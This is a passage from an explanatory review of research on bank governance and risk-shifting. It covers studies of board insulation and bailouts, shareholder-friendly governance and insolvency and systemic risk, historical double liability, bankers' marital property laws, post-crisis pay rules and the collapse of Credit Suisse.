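This test contradicts the second explanation. The researchers identified 14 banks that were too weak to receive capital and counted them with the rescued banks. If the insulated banks had been the weak ones, the difference should have shrunk, but it grew. The main result also held when the researchers left out the largest banks and those that repaid the money within a year.

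The third explanation, that managers stayed away to protect their pay, is harder to rule out. If it were right, the researchers would expect insulation to be more closely related to applying for the money than to receiving it, when in fact it was less closely related. But managers could also apply, learn the terms and then refuse. Insulated banks were much more likely to do this, although only about 18 of the 126 approved banks in this test refused.

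Ferreira and his co-authors take the refusals as evidence of financial strength, because regulators had approved these banks for investment and the banks believed they could manage without the money. But regulators had also approved the banks that accepted, so approval does not show that the banks that refused were stronger. They acknowledge in the working paper that a refusal could instead be a symptom of bad governance.

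Some other research supports the idea that stronger banks stayed out. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Bayazitova and Shivdasani found that weaker banks were more likely to apply, and Taliaferro found that banks with more exposure to troubled asset types were more likely to take part. But Ng, Vasvari and Wittenberg-Moerman found that the banks that took part had sounder finances than those that did not, even though their shares did worse while the programme was starting.

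### No difference in profits or share prices

If insulated banks were stronger, they should also have done better on other measures. Ferreira and his co-authors found that insulation in 2003 did not predict return on assets or Tobin's q in 2007 or 2008. Tobin's q is the ratio of market value to asset value, which Laeven and Levine used to measure franchise value. Insulation also did not predict share returns, either from 2003 to 2006 or in 2007 and 2008.

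Ferreira and his co-authors call this a puzzle. They suggest that profits and market values are noisy, and that bailouts improved both at the rescued banks. Government money could have hidden a difference in 2008, but the programme began only in October of that year, so it cannot explain the results for 2007. However, many banks' losses came after 2007, so that year's accounts might not have shown which banks were weak. They also accept that insulation may have predicted bailouts for reasons unrelated to performance.

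The share returns seem to conflict with the results of Beltratti and Stulz and of Erkens and his co-authors, who found that shareholders lost more at firms with shareholder-friendly boards or more institutional investors. Those studies covered large firms in many countries, while many of the banks here were small American lenders. They also did not measure how easily shareholders could remove the board, which can be almost impossible even when the board follows every recommended practice.

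### Did shareholder pressure weaken the banks?

Ferreira and colleagues claim that the index predicts bailouts, but not that weak insulation caused them, because whatever led a bank to choose its charter may also have affected its business. They find it somewhat reassuring that adding controls did not shrink the estimate, since a missing factor would have to be closely related to insulation but only weakly related to those controls to explain the result away.

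Local housing markets are one possible explanation. The study controls for the state where a bank was incorporated, which might not be the state where it lent. A bank incorporated in Delaware could have made most of its loans in Florida, where house prices fell much further than in many other states.

The researchers prefer the explanation from risk-shifting theory, that managers insulated from shareholders were freer to stay cautious. But there is little evidence that less insulated banks took more risk. In the working paper, insulation was only weakly linked to leverage, bad loans and share-price volatility before the crisis.

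The working paper did find differences in the banks' business. From 2003 to 2006, income from sources other than interest, such as fees and trading, fell by about a fifth more relative to interest income at insulated banks. Level 3 assets also made up about half a percentage point less of insulated banks' total assets in 2008. These are complex, rarely traded assets that a bank values with its own models because they have no market prices.

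Both findings suggest that insulated managers kept to traditional lending, but neither explains much about the bailouts. The average bank's equity was roughly 9 per cent of its assets, so losing extra Level 3 assets worth half a per cent of total assets would have reduced its equity by only about 6 per cent. In the 2021 article, banks that earned more of their income from sources other than interest were, if anything, less likely to be bailed out.

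### The dispute over insulation

Economists and lawyers were debating whether to insulate boards from shareholders long before the crisis, mostly in the context of ordinary companies. Defenders of insulation say that impatient investors push managers to raise short-term profits, for example by cutting research, and that a protected board can plan further ahead. Bebchuk (2013) rejects this view in *The Myth that Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value*. He accepts that shareholder pressure may sometimes distort long-term decisions, but argues that defenders of insulation ignore the harm done by protecting bad managers.

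Bebchuk cites a large body of evidence on those costs. Managers who were better protected from takeovers were paid more and were more likely to expand their companies through acquisitions. At companies with staggered boards, pay depended less on performance, and so did the chief executive's chance of losing the job. Several studies, including one by Bebchuk and Cohen on staggered boards from 1990 to 2001, also found that companies with more insulated boards had lower market values.

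Bebchuk adds that investors with long horizons don't seem to want the protection. Public pension funds generally support annual elections for all directors. Over three years, proposals to end staggered boards at large American companies in the S&P 500 won more than 75 per cent of the votes on average. He argues that anyone who thinks these investors have misunderstood their own interests should produce evidence.

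By contrast, Cremers and co-authors find evidence that activist hedge funds profit at the expense of firms' long-term value, and conclude that staggered boards can deter them. Ferreira and his co-authors say the effect of staggered boards on company value is still controversial.

*The Case against Shareholder Empowerment* (Bratton and Wachter, 2010) uses the financial crisis to argue against giving shareholders more power, as many reformers wanted to do after the crash. Bratton and Wachter argue that managers under such power have one instruction, to maximise the share price. Managers at a critical group of financial firms had done that by raising the earnings that investors could see and failing to account for risks that investors mostly could not see. Before the crisis, shareholders had rewarded firms that borrowed heavily and took large risks, and had penalised firms that did not.

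Bratton and Wachter accept that managers were mainly responsible for the disaster. They judge a reform by whether more shareholder power would have improved risk management before the crisis, and they see no plausible reason to think it would have. Beltratti and Stulz's share price data support this view, since shares in the banks that later did worst had risen most in 2006.

Their argument differs from the risk-shifting explanation because it depends on shareholders misjudging the risk. If that was the problem, better disclosure might solve it, but it would not deter shareholders who gain from the safety net.

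Bebchuk could be right about most companies and still be wrong about banks, because he judges insulation by its effect on companies and their shareholders. If a bank manager turns down a gamble that would benefit shareholders mainly at the deposit insurer's expense, the share price will be lower than it could have been. By Bebchuk's standard the manager has done badly, although the public is better off. His evidence from investors' votes has the same problem, because a pension fund with small stakes in many banks may also gain from such gambles.

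However, insulation makes a bank safer only if its managers are more cautious than its shareholders. A protected manager who wants to build an empire can endanger a bank. In Ferreira's sample, banks that made more acquisitions were more likely to be bailed out, though this may only reflect their size. The insulated banks in the sample averaged 1.5 acquisitions each from 2003 to 2006, compared with 1.8 at the other banks. This does not fit Bebchuk's account of empire building, but the other banks were much larger.

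## Large banks and countries with generous rescues

If shareholders want risk because someone else pays for part of a failure, their influence should increase risk most at banks that a government is likely to rescue. Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate governance of banks and financial stability*, tested this more directly than the studies described so far. They report that shareholder-friendly governance is associated with more risk to the bank and to the financial system, specifically at larger banks and at banks in countries with generous safety nets.

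The detailed figures below come from the 2014 working paper *Corporate Governance and Bank Insolvency Risk* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues), which covers the risk of individual banks but not systemic risk.

### Comparing each bank with itself

The working paper uses about 3,000 yearly observations of banks in 22 countries from 2004 to 2008, roughly three-quarters of them American. A bank's score on the governance index is the number of shareholder-friendly practices it follows, out of 44. The data come from Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. Twenty-five of the practices concern the board, ten concern pay and share ownership, six concern takeovers and three concern auditing. A bank gains a point, for example, if shareholders elect every director each year or can call a special meeting. The average score was 25, with a standard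 deviation of 3.6.

Anginer and colleagues used bank fixed effects to compare each bank with itself in different years, so permanent differences between banks can't explain the results. They also adjusted for changes that affected all banks in the same year, and related each year's risk to the previous year's governance.

When a bank's governance became more shareholder-friendly, its z-score and distance to default both fell. The coefficients were −0.027 for the log z-score and −0.029 for distance to default. An index score one standard deviation higher implies small differences in both measures, with a z-score about 9 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1 to 17 per cent) and a distance to default 0.1 lower, against an average of 6.3. Of the four parts of the index, only the board items had a significant relationship with either measure.

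### Bank size and public finances

The average hides a large difference between big and small banks. When the researchers allowed the relationship to vary with size, the coefficient on the governance index for distance to default became

0.258 − 0.033 × ln(A)

where ln(A) is the natural logarithm of the bank's assets in millions of dollars. The table shows what this implies for an index score one standard deviation higher.

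| Bank's total assets | Change in distance to default |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | +0.1 |
| $10 billion | −0.2 |
| $100 billion | −0.4 |
| $1 trillion | −0.7 |

At the largest banks, shareholder-friendly governance was associated with risk about a third of a standard deviation higher, which is big enough to matter. At banks with less than about $2.5 billion in assets, it was associated with slightly lower risk.

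By contrast, the estimated effect of size on the z-score was small and not statistically significant, so the evidence on size alone comes mainly from share prices. But the researchers calculated z-scores from as few as three years of profits, and the measure may be too crude to detect an effect.

A government's promise to rescue banks is also worth more if the government can afford to keep it. Anginer and colleagues measured that ability by the government's budget balance as a share of national output. Shareholder-friendly governance was associated with a lower distance to default, especially in countries with stronger budgets. When they considered bank size and public finances together, the association was strongest at large banks in fiscally strong countries, and this time it held for the z-score as well as distance to default.

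Risk-shifting can explain why bank size and the government's finances both matter, because a gamble is worth more to shareholders when the likelihood of a rescue keeps the bank's borrowing cheap. These differences are hard to explain if powerful shareholders simply like risk, since they would presumably want it at small banks too, whatever the state of the government's budget. The result also complements Laeven and Levine's finding that large owners were associated with more risk mainly where deposits were insured.

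However, size could also matter because large banks have more ways to take risk, such as trading and complex securities, and their shareholders may be more diversified. The budget results don't rely on bank size, but the timing of the crisis could distort them. All American banks share the same budget balance in a given year, and the American deficit shrank between 2004 and 2007. Because the researchers compared risk with the previous year's budget, they paired the smallest of these deficits with risk in 2008. If the crisis hit shareholder-friendly banks harder for any reason, some of that could be mistaken for an effect of sound public finances.

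### What the guarantee was worth

Risk-shifting also implies that shareholder-friendly banks should get more value from the safety net. Anginer and colleagues estimated that value by treating the government's guarantee as a put option, as Merton had done. For each dollar of a bank's debts, a year's guarantee is worth

N(h) − (V/X) × N(h − s), where h = [ln(X/V) + s²/2] / s

Here V is the value of the bank's assets, X is its debt and s is the yearly volatility of its assets. N(h) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below h.

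For a bank with 100 in assets, 92 in debts and asset volatility of 4 per cent, the guarantee is worth about 0.03 cents per dollar of debt. If volatility rises to 5 per cent, it is worth about 0.10 cents. For a bank with $100 billion in debts, that rise would increase the guarantee's value from $28 million to about $100 million a year.

The guarantee's estimated value was higher at banks with shareholder-friendly governance, and the relationship was stronger at large banks. This fits the theory but adds less evidence than it seems to, because the researchers calculated the guarantee from the same share prices, debts and option model as distance to default. A bank that looks riskier on one measure will therefore usually look riskier on the other. The formula also assumes that the government covers all debts at every bank.

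In other results, based partly on the banks' accounts, more shareholder-friendly banks had more bad loans and less tangible equity relative to their assets. Their lending also followed the economy somewhat more closely, although this estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

During booms, these banks reported relatively few bad loans. Anginer and colleagues suggest that the banks may have understated the number so that they could keep lending. A more innocent explanation is that a bank that lends quickly in a boom has many new loans, and borrowers have not yet had time to stop paying.

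### Other companies and new rules

Shareholder influence can increase risk outside banking too. John, Litov and Yeung, whom Anginer and colleagues cite, found that stronger investor protection was associated with more risk-taking and faster growth at non-financial firms in many countries. Greater risk at shareholder-friendly banks therefore does not by itself show that the safety net is responsible.

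The 2018 article therefore compares banks with non-financial firms. Suppose the same improvement in governance raised a measure of risk by 2 points at non-financial firms and by 5 points at banks. Shareholder influence in general could explain 2 of the 5 points, and something specific to banks would have to explain the other 3. Anginer and colleagues report that the comparison confirmed their findings.

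The safety net is the obvious explanation for such a difference, but heavy borrowing could also contribute. Banks borrow far more than most companies, and this can lead to risk-shifting even without a guarantee if lenders can't see how risky the assets are. The comparison is therefore most convincing alongside the evidence on bank size and public finances, because heavy borrowing doesn't explain why a government's budget would matter.

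Anginer and colleagues also examined how bank risk changed around a regulatory change in governance that they describe as exogenous, meaning that the banks' own plans did not cause it. Low's study of takeover protection shows how such a test can work. Delaware companies gained more protection from takeovers in the mid-1990s, and Low found that their managers responded by reducing risk. Companies in other states can serve as a comparison, showing what would probably have happened without the change.

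This kind of test shows causation for banks only if risk at those that had to change their governance would otherwise have followed the same trend as risk at the others. If lawmakers acted because the riskiest banks had caused a scandal, those banks might have changed their business anyway to satisfy regulators or nervous customers. The test would also fail if another law that affected risk took effect at the same time, or if banks changed their strategy early because they expected the rule.

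The working paper also tests for causation, using the average governance score of other banks in the same country and year as an instrumental variable, much as Laeven and Levine used the average stakes of other banks' owners. The results were very similar to the main ones.

*Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020. Differences between countries explained most of the variation in board independence, and the researchers think regulation is the most likely reason. If the law largely determines who sits on a board, risky banks are less likely to have chosen shareholder-friendly boards to suit their plans.

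But the instrument has the same weakness as Laeven and Levine's, because national conditions can affect both governance and risk. The average governance score of American banks rose from 23.3 in 2003 to 26.5 in 2007, partly because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals. Elsewhere the average rose only from 24.4 to 24.8. Over those years, American banks also took part in the mortgage boom that led to the crisis, so the instrument can't easily separate the effect of the governance changes from the effect of the boom.

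### Bank capital and executives' own money

Shareholders can also shift losses to others by keeping less of their own money in the bank. *Corporate governance and bank capitalization strategies* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues, 2015; published in a journal in 2016) studied this choice in an international sample of banks from 2003 to 2011, although its governance results cover only 2004 to 2008. It compared banks in the same country and year, using four accounting measures of capital and one based on share prices.

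Three shareholder-friendly features were associated with less capital on at least one of the accounting measures: a chairman who was not also the chief executive, a board of intermediate size, and no takeover defences. The evidence for the first was weak, since the estimate was significant for only one measure and only at the 10 per cent level. The evidence for board size was stronger: banks with boards of roughly nine to twelve directors, which the researchers considered most effective for shareholders, had less equity relative to total assets. Their regulatory capital ratios, which give safer assets less weight, were about the same as other banks'.

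The proportion of independent directors had no significant relationship with any of the accounting measures. Takeover defences were associated with more capital in the accounts but less capital at market prices, and the accounting result reversed among banks outside the United States. Capital also did not depend consistently on public finances. Anginer and colleagues call the evidence on public finances inconclusive, and they do not claim to have shown that governance caused lower capital. Of their two main studies, this one provides weaker evidence of risk-shifting.

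They still warn that separating the roles of chairman and chief executive may lead a bank to take more risk if the new chairman serves shareholders more faithfully. Supervisors usually expect such a separation to make a bank safer. In 2013, a regulator prompted Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, to give up chairing its main banking subsidiary.

By contrast, banks had more capital on all four accounting measures when the chief executive's shares were worth more relative to annual cash pay. Among American banks, for which the pay incentives discussed earlier could also be calculated, a larger dollar incentive went with more capital on two of the five measures, and greater sensitivity to volatility went with less capital on the same two.

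One would expect this result if executives with much of their wealth in one bank want to protect that wealth, unless their options give them enough to gain from volatility. It weakens the claim that equity holdings make executives reckless, which some readers drew from the finding that banks whose chief executives had larger dollar incentives did worse in the crisis. Anginer and colleagues also cite Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch, who found that American commercial banks were much less likely to fail between 2007 and 2010 if their outside directors and chief officers held many shares.

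It also does not show that large shareholdings make executives careful. Well-capitalised banks may have more valuable shares, which would raise the value of their chief executives' holdings without changing how anyone behaved. A bank can also hold plenty of capital and still buy assets that later collapse in value.

After a sharp fall in profits, banks whose chief executives had more wealth in shares and options were more likely to keep paying dividends or buying back shares, which uses up capital when the bank may need it most. Some of these banks could perhaps afford this because they had started with more capital. Executives may also have feared that a cut would alarm investors and reduce the value of their own holdings. Banks with medium-sized boards, or with a chairman separate from the chief executive, were more likely to cut payouts, possibly because they had less capital left or because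 regulators insisted.

### Risk to the whole system

The measures used so far show how likely a bank is to get into trouble, but not whether other banks would be in trouble at the same time. Suppose ten banks each have a 2 per cent chance of failing this year. If their problems are unrelated, there is almost no chance that all ten will fail. If they all hold the same kind of mortgages, the chance that all ten will fail could be close to 2 per cent. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, but the second case is far more dangerous for the public.

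Researchers can measure systemic risk by calculating how much a bank's shares usually fall on the stock market's worst days, or how much worse the financial system's likely losses are when that bank is in distress. They can also estimate how much capital the bank would lack in a crisis. If a market collapse reduced the equity of the bank with 92 in debts from 8 to 4, the bank would have 96 in assets. If it needed equity equal to 8 per cent of assets, it would be about 3.7 short. Other banks might be unable to supply the missing capital because they would be short of it too.

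These measures rely heavily on share prices, so they may understate the danger from the banks that governments are most likely to save. They are also better at identifying banks that get into trouble together than at identifying which bank caused the trouble.

Anginer and colleagues found that shareholder-friendly governance went with higher systemic risk. This matters because systemic risk is closer to external harm than a bank's own chance of failure. Shareholders may even benefit if their bank would fail alongside many others, since a government is more likely to step in when the whole system is at risk.

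Addo, Hussain and Iqbal (2021), in *Corporate Governance and Banking Systemic Risk*, found a more conditional relationship at 38 large European banks from 2000 to 2016. They used the absorption ratio, the share of the variation in a group of share prices that a few common factors can explain. When it is high, the banks' shares tend to rise and fall together. They examined board size, independence, the presence of women and meeting frequency separately instead of combining them into an index.

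These board features had varying effects on systemic risk on their own, but strong boards combined with institutional investors were associated with higher systemic risk. This fits the theory fairly well, because institutions are usually diversified owners, and a strong board may make managers more responsive to them. It also suggests that results from a board index can depend on who owns the bank. However, all 38 banks were in a category that regulators created after the crisis for banks important to their national economies, so the study cannot show whether the relationship is weaker at small banks with little prospect of rescue.

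### More recent evidence on who gains and loses

The 2026 ECGI analysis argues that risk-shifting is the main problem of bank governance, and that reforms giving shareholders more influence have made it worse. Some of its best evidence comes from the pandemic, when regulators restricted payouts to shareholders at large American banks in 2020 and later relaxed the restrictions. Fringuellotti and Kroen found that the banks' shares lost value and their debt gained value when the restrictions began. When regulators relaxed them, shares rose and insurance against the banks' default became more expensive. Banks constrained by the limits also lent less to risky borrowers.

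The opposite movements in share and debt values suggest that payouts transferred value from creditors to shareholders. If the restrictions had only revealed bad news about the banks, both shares and debt should have lost value. This is stronger evidence of a conflict between the two groups than most comparisons between banks provide, but it does not test whether banks with more powerful shareholders exploit the conflict more.

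The ECGI analysis cites some evidence against its own argument. Peydró and others found that fragile Italian banks reduced their risk during crises, although theory suggests that weak banks have the most to gain from gambling. The ECGI analysis argues that a bank can reduce its measured risk while moving into assets with better payoffs for shareholders. That is possible, but the theory becomes very hard to test if neither a rise nor a fall in measured risk can count as evidence against risk-shifting.

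Germany's state-owned regional banks, the Landesbanken, are a different kind of counterexample. Hau and Thum found that they lost three times as much as private banks in 2007 and 2008. Their supervisory boards included political appointees who often knew little about finance. A bank can evidently make disastrous investments without pressure from private shareholders to take risks, so weakening shareholders would help only if whoever replaced them could recognise a bad risk and had a reason to refuse it.

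## What happened when bankers had to bear more of the loss

Most of the studies so far compare banks whose shareholders had different amounts of power. Another way to test risk-shifting is to compare bankers who would have paid different shares of the cost of a failure. If owners gamble because other people bear part of the loss, they should gamble less when the law makes them bear more of it. American banks before the 1930s are useful for this test because, when a bank failed, the law often made shareholders pay in more money on top of losing their investment. Since 2008, regulators have mostly tried to change what executives, rather than shareholders, stand to lose.

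### A second payment from shareholders

From the 1810s, several American states imposed double liability on bank shareholders. When a bank failed, its shareholders lost their investment and could also owe up to the par value of their shares, an amount the bank fixed when it issued them.

Suppose the bank with 92 in deposits and 8 in equity has shares with a total par value of 8. The safe plan still gives the owners 10, and the good outcome of the risky plan still gives them 24. In the bad outcome, the bank's assets of 84 are 8 less than it owes, and the owners must pay the difference, which leaves them with −8. This lowers their average from the risky plan from 12 to 8, less than the 10 from the safe plan, so they now prefer the safe plan without a regulator having to judge how risky the bank's assets are.

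This works only if the owners can pay. If they actually pay c after a failure, the risky plan is worth (24 − c)/2 to them on average. That is less than 10 only when c is more than 4, so the rule doesn't deter owners who expect to pay less than half of what they owe.

Because the owners' payment is capped, double liability deters moderate gambles better than very large ones. An even riskier plan might leave the bank with either 140 or 60. The owners would receive 48 or pay 8, an average gain of 20, so they would choose it over the safe plan despite double liability. In the bad outcome, depositors or their insurer would still lose 24 after the owners had paid.

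Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared American banks in states with double liability to banks with ordinary limited liability before the Great Depression. The results suggest that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. One likely reason is that a depression ruins many shareholders at the same time as their bank, so they cannot make the second payment. Even careful banks can fail when many of their borrowers stop paying, so bank failures in hard times do not show that the owners had taken excessive risks.

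Grossman, like Macey and Miller before him, found higher leverage at banks with double liability, according to a paper quoted by the economist Arnold Kling. This seems to contradict the theory. The paper's explanation is that the shareholders' promise of a second payment worked like extra capital that did not appear on the balance sheet. Suppose one bank has 94 in deposits, 6 in equity and a possible second payment of 6, while another has 92 in deposits, 8 in equity and no second payment. The first bank looks more fragile, but its owners stand to lose 12 before its depositors lose anything, compared with 8 at the second.

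The same promise may have made depositors less watchful. Without deposit insurance, they had reason to withdraw their money or demand more interest when a bank looked risky. They had less reason to do so if they expected shareholders to cover their losses, which would make it cheaper for the bank to take risks. In theory this could cancel out the owners' extra caution, but Grossman's result suggests that it did not do so completely.

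States did not adopt these laws at random, which weakens the comparison between them. A state that distrusted banks might have imposed double liability and also supervised its banks more strictly. Wilson and Kane (1996), in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, tested whether shareholders and creditors had settled on the liability terms that suited them best. They concluded that this could explain both why extended liability lasted so long and why it disappeared in the 1930s. If so, the banks that accepted double liability may have been those that planned to be careful anyway.

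Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking*, studied the banking laws of 1933 and 1935, focusing on owners' liability for their banks' losses. Economists cite their work alongside Grossman's as evidence that owners take less risk when they have more of their own money at stake. But those laws also created federal deposit insurance, which gives owners a separate reason to take more risk, so it is hard to tell how much each change mattered.

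The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* proposes bringing back extended liability for insured banks. The rule would shift rare, large losses from the deposit insurer to the shareholders without restricting what a bank could do. Making depositors bear part of a loss would also encourage caution, but it would give them a reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, as they did at the British lender Northern Rock in 2007.

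Collecting money from liable shareholders would be much harder today than in the nineteenth century. A small-town bank might have had a few dozen shareholders whose property everyone knew. A large modern bank has shareholders all over the world, many of whom own its shares through funds. Anyone who sees trouble coming can also sell to someone who couldn't pay. Personal liability is easier to enforce against the few people who run a bank.

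### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

In nineteenth-century America, a husband traditionally gained control of much of the property his wife brought to the marriage, and his creditors could take it if he could not pay his debts. New England states then passed laws that protected the property of newly married women from their husbands' creditors. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have different amounts to lose because one had married before the law and the other after it.

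*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study New England banks from 1867 to 1880. By then most banks in the region had national charters. Shareholders in national banks owed a second payment if the bank failed, so a bank president who owned many shares could owe a large sum.

Suppose a president has $20,000 of his own, his wife has inherited another $20,000, and the failure of his bank leaves him owing $30,000. If they married before the law, the creditors can take all $30,000 and the couple keep $10,000. If they married after it, the creditors can take only his $20,000, so the couple keep $20,000 and the creditors lose $10,000. A president who married after the law therefore has less to lose from a gamble, even if he owns just as much of the bank.

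The results match this prediction closely. Banks whose managers had married after such a law passed borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. Delays in admitting losses can make the riskiest banks look safe on accounting measures such as the z-score.

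Bankers who married after a law were probably younger on average, and younger people may take more risk anyway. But the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which age alone would not explain. Banks with risky plans may also have preferred presidents whose household wealth was protected. Even so, few bankers would have chosen a wedding date to suit a lending strategy, so comparing bankers by when they married gives better evidence about cause than comparing banks with different owners.

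American depositors had no federal insurance in this period, yet bankers with less liability took more risk. Limited liability can therefore encourage risk-shifting even without a safety net. This is hard to reconcile with Laeven and Levine's finding that large owners were associated with more risk mainly where deposits were insured. One possible explanation is that nineteenth-century depositors could not see what their bank was doing, particularly if it hid its losses.

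If liability had made bankers too timid, useful businesses might have gone without loans. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this effect among about 1,000 firms in the 1870 Census of Manufactures. They studied which firms used steam power, a new technology that needed a large upfront investment. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the bank presidents managing that capital had married before or after a law that limited the liability of newly married bankers.

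That is somewhat reassuring, but a test of one technology in one year could easily miss a modest effect. Waikar (2018), in an article for Stanford's business school, summarises the research as showing that banks are better off when managers are liable for bad investments. The study supports the narrower conclusion that banks with liable managers were safer and lost less in a depression. Whether those banks were better off overall also depends on what they earned in good years.

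### National banks in the 1890s

A large shareholding, like personal liability, gives managers something to lose. Modern evidence on shareholdings is mixed, partly because deposit insurance and expected rescues may give even a chief executive with a large stake a reason to gamble. Calomiris and Carlson (2016), in *Corporate governance and risk management at unprotected banks*, avoided this problem by studying national banks in the 1890s, which had neither deposit insurance nor other government support.

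One study compared banks by their managers' ownership stakes and their reliance on formal governance, meaning explicit arrangements for overseeing managers. Banks whose managers owned more usually had less formal governance. Those managers paid themselves higher salaries and borrowed more from their own banks, but their banks also aimed for a lower risk of default.

By the usual standards, these banks looked badly governed. Suppose a manager owns 60 per cent of a bank and lends himself money at a low rate that costs the bank $1,000. He gains $1,000 as a borrower and loses $600 as an owner, and the other shareholders lose $400. Formal oversight can prevent such loans, and it was associated with less lending to managers. But it protects minority shareholders, whereas depositors mainly need the bank to survive.

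The finding contrasts with Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result that banks whose chief executives had larger dollar incentives did worse in the 2008 crisis. One possible reason is the absence of a safety net. Another is double liability, since a manager with many shares in a national bank faced a large second payment if it failed. The two explanations are hard to separate in this study because all national banks operated under the same law.

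The private benefits may themselves have made managers careful, as the theory of cautious managers predicts, because a manager who draws a high salary and borrows cheaply from the bank loses both if it closes. The shareholding would then matter less than it appears to. A manager with most of his wealth in one bank may also have chosen a safe local business to begin with, which would produce the same pattern even if ownership did not change anyone's behaviour.

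### What the post-crisis pay rules changed

After 2008, governments kept limited liability for bank shareholders and concentrated on executives' pay. Their reforms were mainly shareholder votes on pay, delayed payment, recovery of past pay, and limits on bonuses.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires listed companies to hold a say-on-pay vote at least every three years, but the result is not binding. In the European Union, a 2010 directive introduced rules on delaying bonuses and on clawback, which means taking back pay an executive has already received. A 2013 directive limited variable pay, mainly bonuses, to 100 per cent of fixed pay, or 200 per cent if shareholders agreed. A 2019 directive lengthened the delay to five years for senior staff and required banks to pay at least half of variable pay in shares or similar instruments.

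The table shows how differently these rules can work by comparing the average value of an executive's pay under each of the bank's two plans. It assumes that the executive owns 1 per cent of the original bank, whose owners face no second payment, and it ignores any risk of losing the job.

| Pay arrangement | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the executive can sell at any time | 0.10 | 0.12 |
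| The same shares, locked for five years | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| The same shares, and 0.10 of past pay returned if the bank fails | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| The same shares, plus a bond that pays 0.10 unless the bank fails | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Locking up the shares does not change which plan the executive prefers. Clawback and the bond both do, because they make the executive lose more when the bank fails. In this example, either is enough if it puts more than 0.04 at risk.

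Becht, Bolton and Röell make the same point about deferral in their January 2026 ECGI analysis. Post-crisis reports attributed the problem to short-term thinking, so they recommended tying pay to long-term shareholder value. But shareholders in a heavily indebted bank gain from volatility whether they hold their shares for one year or for five. Becht, Bolton and Röell therefore argue that say on pay, deferred shares and closer shareholder engagement increased risk-taking by making managers serve shareholders more faithfully.

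Deferring a bonus can reduce its expected value as well as delay it, so the argument goes too far when it treats deferral as a change in timing only. Suppose a strategy earns an executive an extra $1 million bonus each year but has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the bank in any year. If the bank pays the bonuses at once, the executive keeps everything earned before the collapse. If it holds back each bonus for five years and cancels unpaid bonuses when it fails, about $5 million is at risk at any time. The executive's expected loss is then $500,000 a year, half the annual bonus.

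Deferral can therefore discourage strategies that look profitable for several years before they fail, such as the one Bhagat and Bolton described. It does less to discourage a gamble that raises the value of the shares at the expense of creditors, because the executive still gains on average from taking it.

In theory, clawback is more powerful, but the American version applies narrowly. Under the final rules of 2022, a listed company must recover bonuses from the previous three years if it has to correct its accounts because of a serious breach of reporting rules, even if the executive did nothing wrong. A bank that loses billions on a reckless trade and reports the loss accurately has nothing to correct, so the rule does not apply.

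The effect of the European bonus cap depends on how banks respond. Suppose an executive has a salary of €1 million and can earn a bonus of up to €3 million. A bank could comply by raising the salary to €2 million and limiting the bonus to €2 million, leaving maximum pay unchanged. The executive then has less to gain from a successful gamble and a larger salary to lose if the bank fails. But after a bad year that the bank survives, the executive earns €2 million instead of €1 million. The evidence for the cap was also limited, since the size of cash bonuses did not predict losses in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study.

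Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires six agencies to prohibit pay arrangements that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but could not agree on a final one. When a congressional committee asked the Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, about the rule in March 2024, he said he would first like to understand the problem it was meant to solve. Four of the agencies proposed the 2016 version again that May, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, did not join them.

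Becht and colleagues also cite savings institutions in the 1980s as evidence that shareholders are the source of the risk. Hermalin and Wallace found that mutual institutions, which have no outside shareholders, took significantly less risk than those that issued shares, and later studies confirmed this. The comparison supports the theory because many institutions of both kinds took insured deposits. But mutuals find it harder to raise money for rapid growth, so institutions that wanted to expand may have chosen to issue shares.

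Another example is New Century, an American mortgage lender that specialised in risky borrowers. According to Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, higher interest rates damaged its existing loans in 2004, and it responded by making many more interest-only loans, which depended more on rising house prices. Its payouts to shareholders rose from 5 to 90 per cent of profits in the same year. The change in lending looks very much like a gamble with creditors' money. The payouts are weaker evidence of this, because New Century became a real estate investment trust that year, and American tax law requires such companies to distribute at least 90 per cent of their taxable income.

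### Credit Suisse

Becht and colleagues' main evidence on the post-crisis rules is the collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023. The bank had adopted say on pay, deferred pay and clawback, and Switzerland had gone further than most countries. A 2013 referendum led to binding shareholder votes on pay, which Credit Suisse first held in 2015.

In 2017, after the bank had made losses for two years, 40 per cent of the votes cast at the annual meeting were against its pay report. The board responded by removing capital ratios from the performance targets for executives' long-term bonuses and replacing them with measures of profitability and shareholder value, including the return on tangible equity. It also raised the number of shares the chief executive had to own from 350,000 to 500,000. Opposition fell to about 14 per cent the next year.

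The redesign is the best evidence for the argument because it shows a specific step from shareholder pressure to weaker incentives to protect creditors. A bank can raise its return on equity by holding less equity, and a capital target discourages that. But the redesign does not show that executives then took more risk, or that shareholders had asked the board to drop the capital targets.

In March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily from several banks, collapsed. That month it also had to close four funds linked to the finance company Greensill, freezing $10 billion of clients' money. Becht and colleagues report that FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, found that the bank's risk management was inadequate and that managers had overruled or ignored risk officers who raised concerns about Archegos.

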